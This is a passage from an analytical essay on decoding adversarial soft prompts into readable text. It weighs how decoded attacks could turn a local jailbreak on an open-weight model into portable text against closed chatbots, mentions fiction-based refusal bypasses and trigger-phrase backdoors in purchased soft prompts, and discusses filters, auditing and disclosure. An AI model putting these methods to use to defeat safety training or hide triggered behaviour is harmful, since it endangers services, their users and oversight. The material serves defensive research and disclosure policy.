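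In another experiment, closer to a jailbreak, Nordby trained soft prompts to make a small chat model predict ordinary text again, as it had before its chat training. Soft prompts of 16 vectors achieved about 94% of the improvement that those of 64 did. This suggests the chat training had not changed the model very much, although the model was small and predicting ordinary text is not the same as answering harmful requests.

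The measurement depends on the optimiser as well as the model. With 16 vectors, a 410-million-parameter model had an error of 1.40 when repeating five tokens, compared with 1.00 for the 70-million-parameter model. The larger model did better with a single vector, so the optimiser may have found a poor solution for it with 16 vectors. Distances are also hard to compare between models whose vectors differ in length, since a longer vector can hold more information.

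A developer could avoid the problem of vector length by comparing copies of one model from before and after a repair. The developer would measure how many vectors it takes to break refusal in each copy, using the same optimiser, the same harmful requests and several random starting points. If it took two vectors before the repair and 30 afterwards, the repair would have made the model harder to break, even though an attack still existed. The developer couldn't tell from this increase alone whether fiction had been the cause. But if training on stories raised the number of vectors needed much more than the same amount of other safety training did, that would be evidence for the decoded explanation that didn't depend on how convincing the text sounded.

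## What readable attacks offer attackers and defenders

Reading a decoded attack may help developers learn what to repair, but it may also give attackers text they can use. Most chatbots accept only text, so an adversarial soft prompt is useless against them unless somebody can turn it into words.

### Turning a local attack into a portable one

Making an adversarial soft prompt requires access to the model's parameters, because the optimiser has to calculate how each number in the vectors affects the answer. Using one requires a way to feed vectors into the model. Chatbot services normally offer neither, but anyone can get both by downloading an open-weight model.

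An attacker who could decode a soft prompt made on a downloaded model could send it as text to any service, without needing to enter vectors. The attack would work only if the service's model shared the weakness. But text has a better chance of transferring than vectors, which almost never worked on independently trained models in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues.

Kongsomjit and colleagues used harmless tasks to test whether their translations of soft prompts made for Llama 3.1 also work on gpt-4o-mini, a closed OpenAI model. The translations scored higher there than on Llama, but all the fluent prompts in the comparison improved, probably because gpt-4o-mini follows instructions better. InSPEcT's descriptions, which were often garbled, did worse on gpt-4o-mini than a generic prompt with no information about the task.

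This is an easy case because developers don't train models to refuse to sort film reviews. A decoded attack would have to overcome another company's safety training. Schwinn and colleagues found that text produced with an attack's help, though not by inverting its vectors, could overcome a model's refusal of harmful requests. They suggest that such attacks might transfer to closed models.

Decoding offers little to someone attacking an open-weight model, who can use the vectors directly or retrain the model. It helps attackers mainly against services that accept only text. But the companies that run those services have an advantage because they can optimise soft prompts against their own models, decode them and fix the weaknesses they find, while outsiders have to work on a different model and hope that the text transfers.

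Transfer would also be good evidence about safety training. If the same text defeated refusal in several independently trained models, the cause would more likely be a gap common to their training than a quirk of one model's internals. Decoded attacks that transfer may therefore be both the most informative and the most dangerous.

### A description or a working text

Decoding an adversarial soft prompt can yield a description of a weakness, such as "The model often misses harmful requests inside stories", or a text that exploits it, such as a particular story that makes the model comply. The translator by Kongsomjit and colleagues doesn't separate the two, because the same sentence explains the soft prompt and serves as a prompt. If the soft prompts were adversarial, choosing the translation that works best, as they did, would favour exploits.

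An attacker needs a working text, but a description can shorten the search for one. Wei and colleagues, for example, used their explanations of why safety training fails to design successful new attacks. Similarly, Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit for ordinary software from a public report of a flaw or from the patch that fixes it.

Anthropic's draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks helps to show what decoding changes. It has four components:

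- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of task it works on
- how easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can obtain the technique

A public technique gets the top score on the last component, and a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. A working attack text would presumably score higher on the third component than a description of the same weakness. Researchers could measure the difference by giving the description to one group of authorised testers but not another. If the informed group found working attacks much faster, the description would be nearly as sensitive as an exploit.

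Defenders also have good reasons to want the exploit. *Securing AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues that reports of flaws in machine-learning systems should include an exploit more often. Defenders can often tell whether ordinary software has a flaw without exploiting it, but this seems harder with machine learning. A developer who heard only that models fail on stories would have to write some stories and try them. If the model refused every time, the developer couldn't tell whether it was safe or the stories were poor tests.

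Some developers pay for exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for one prompt that made the model answer five biosafety questions in a new chat. In July 2026, OpenAI raised the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. A researcher who could explain why safety training failed but had no working prompt would not meet the challenge.

A method could in principle produce the description without anyone writing a jailbreak, because researchers can check an autoencoder's text by intervening on the activations. A correct description, such as "The attack weakens the model's representation of harm", may be useless as a prompt. But a developer who wants to improve the training data would learn more from a description that names a role, a format or a topic, and that kind of description is much easier to turn into a prompt.

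### Training data and filters

A developer who has a description of what working attacks have in common can write many harmful requests of the same kind and train the model to refuse them. The description may not be necessary, though. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If ten working texts are enough, the developer doesn't need to know what they have in common.

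A description would still help the developer check the repair. Suppose all ten examples are stories about chemists. Training on them might make the model resist attacks that use chemists but leave it just as vulnerable to those that use other characters. A developer who suspects fiction is the cause would know to test stories about sailors.

Decoded attacks could also improve filters, which are separate programs that block suspicious requests or answers. Anthropic sets the filters for its Claude Fable 5 model to block some harmless cybersecurity requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this safety margin wider than for earlier models, which causes more false alarms. A description of a weakness could show where a wide margin is worth the extra false alarms. For example, a stricter threshold for technical instructions inside stories might inconvenience few people, whereas blocking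 every story would be absurd.

A filter on incoming text can't detect a soft prompt, which contains no text, and people who run an open-weight model themselves can leave the filter out. A filter on the model's answers may work no matter how the attack is written, so developers who rely on one have less need to decode attacks.

### Auditing soft prompts from third parties

A company that obtains a soft prompt from someone else may want to know what it does. Khashabi and colleagues describe a hypothetical supplier who sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants that discriminates against a minority group. The supplier shows customers the prompt's nearest tokens, which form a harmless description of the task. The customers test the prompt on a few applications, none from that group, and don't notice the discrimination. The waywardness experiments show that a supplier could choose the harmless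 text in advance.

Ordinary testing may also miss behaviour that depends on a trigger phrase, because a customer who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to type it. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes an attack in which a tuned prompt works normally until a certain phrase appears in the input. The survey reports that the hidden behaviour appeared more than 90% of the time in tests on six datasets and three language models, while performance on standard tasks stayed high.

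A trained translator should be harder to fool than nearest-token projection, and it is practical to build. Kongsomjit and colleagues trained one in about three days on a single high-end graphics processor, including the time to make the soft prompts for training. It can translate any number of soft prompts for the same model, though each new model probably needs its own translator. But they trained it on ordinary task instructions, with no examples of hidden triggers, and they didn't test it on soft prompts designed to produce misleading translations.

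Even a fairly good decoder would raise many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 soft prompts are malicious, and that the decoder returns suspicious text for 6 of them and for 5% of the harmless ones. That makes 6 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only

6 / (6 + 50) ≈ 11%

of the suspicious readings would come from malicious soft prompts. This would still be useful for deciding which ones to inspect. The four that escaped would probably include those whose designers had tried hardest to hide them, so a harmless reading should never be enough to approve a soft prompt.

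A cautious customer could throw the vectors away and use the decoded text as the prompt. This would remove anything in the vectors that the text failed to mention, though its wording could still have effects that a reader doesn't expect. However, translations usually work much less well than the soft prompts, so a customer with enough examples of the task would do better to train a new soft prompt.

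### Whether decoding removes a protection

Nordby argues that tools for testing safety should help make models robust without showing attackers how to break them. Soft prompts seem to qualify, because they need access to the model that ordinary services don't provide. Nordby expects them to be most useful inside the companies that build the models and in authorised evaluations by outsiders, but accepts that a text with a similar effect often exists in principle. If a decoder could find that text, soft prompts would lose much of this protection against misuse.

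How much they would lose depends on who has the model's parameters. If a company published an adversarial soft prompt for a closed model, outsiders couldn't run it or easily decode it, since decoding requires at least the model's embedding table and usually the model itself. Nordby's argument is strong in this case, as long as the company doesn't also publish the decoded text.

For an open-weight model, keeping adversarial soft prompts secret achieves little because anyone with the right skills can make new ones. A good decoder is harder to get. Kongsomjit and colleagues released their translators publicly, which seems reasonable for tools trained on harmless tasks. The developers of a decoder that reliably turned adversarial soft prompts into working jailbreaks in text would have a strong case for restricting access to it.

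Researchers can publish some results without this risk. Nordby's measure, the number of vectors needed to break refusal, shows how robust a model is without revealing any text that breaks it.

### Reporting a decoded attack

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software traditionally reports it privately, gives the company a few months to fix it and then publishes. Anthropic describes a long-standing view among security experts that this practice, known as responsible disclosure, helps defenders more than attackers.

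That reasoning assumes a fix reaches the people at risk. A company can update its own service, but it can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Those copies are vulnerable to soft prompts and retraining anyway, so publishing a decoded text adds little danger. The greater danger is that the text also works on other companies' services, so a researcher has to warn those companies as well as the one whose model they used to find it.

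Many companies make reporting flaws difficult. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 36% of the 264 companies they examined had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their programmes. Researchers have done much of the work on decoding soft prompts on Meta's Llama models. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

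Channels for reporting jailbreaks often come with a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's covers every prompt, answer and finding in its biology programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that such agreements don't clearly allow a participant to warn a second company about a jailbreak that affects both. Someone who found a decoded attack that works on several companies' models would need to give that warning. By contrast, Anthropic's newer channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets anyone submit without signing an agreement, warn other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

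The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that the group's members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have confidentially shared collections of jailbreaks with one another. This gives defenders working attacks to study without making them public, but it doesn't help developers outside the group.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential while letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. They also want an independent organisation to receive reports and alert every affected company at once. FLARE-AI, a tool researchers released in July 2026, already passes reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber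 Security Centre and AI Security Institute think bounty programmes for reporting flaws could be a useful strategy.

The proposal would suit decoded attacks because it keeps the exploit private and eventually makes the description public. But even a general description could be dangerous if it revealed a gap in safety training that many developers shared and only one had fixed. The waiting period should be long enough for the others to test their own models.

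Keeping the exploit private also makes the explanation harder to check. If a team claimed that fiction explained a failure of safety training, outsiders would need the soft prompt and the intervention results to judge the claim. For an older open-weight model, the team could probably publish both at little risk and give the decoded text only to vetted researchers.
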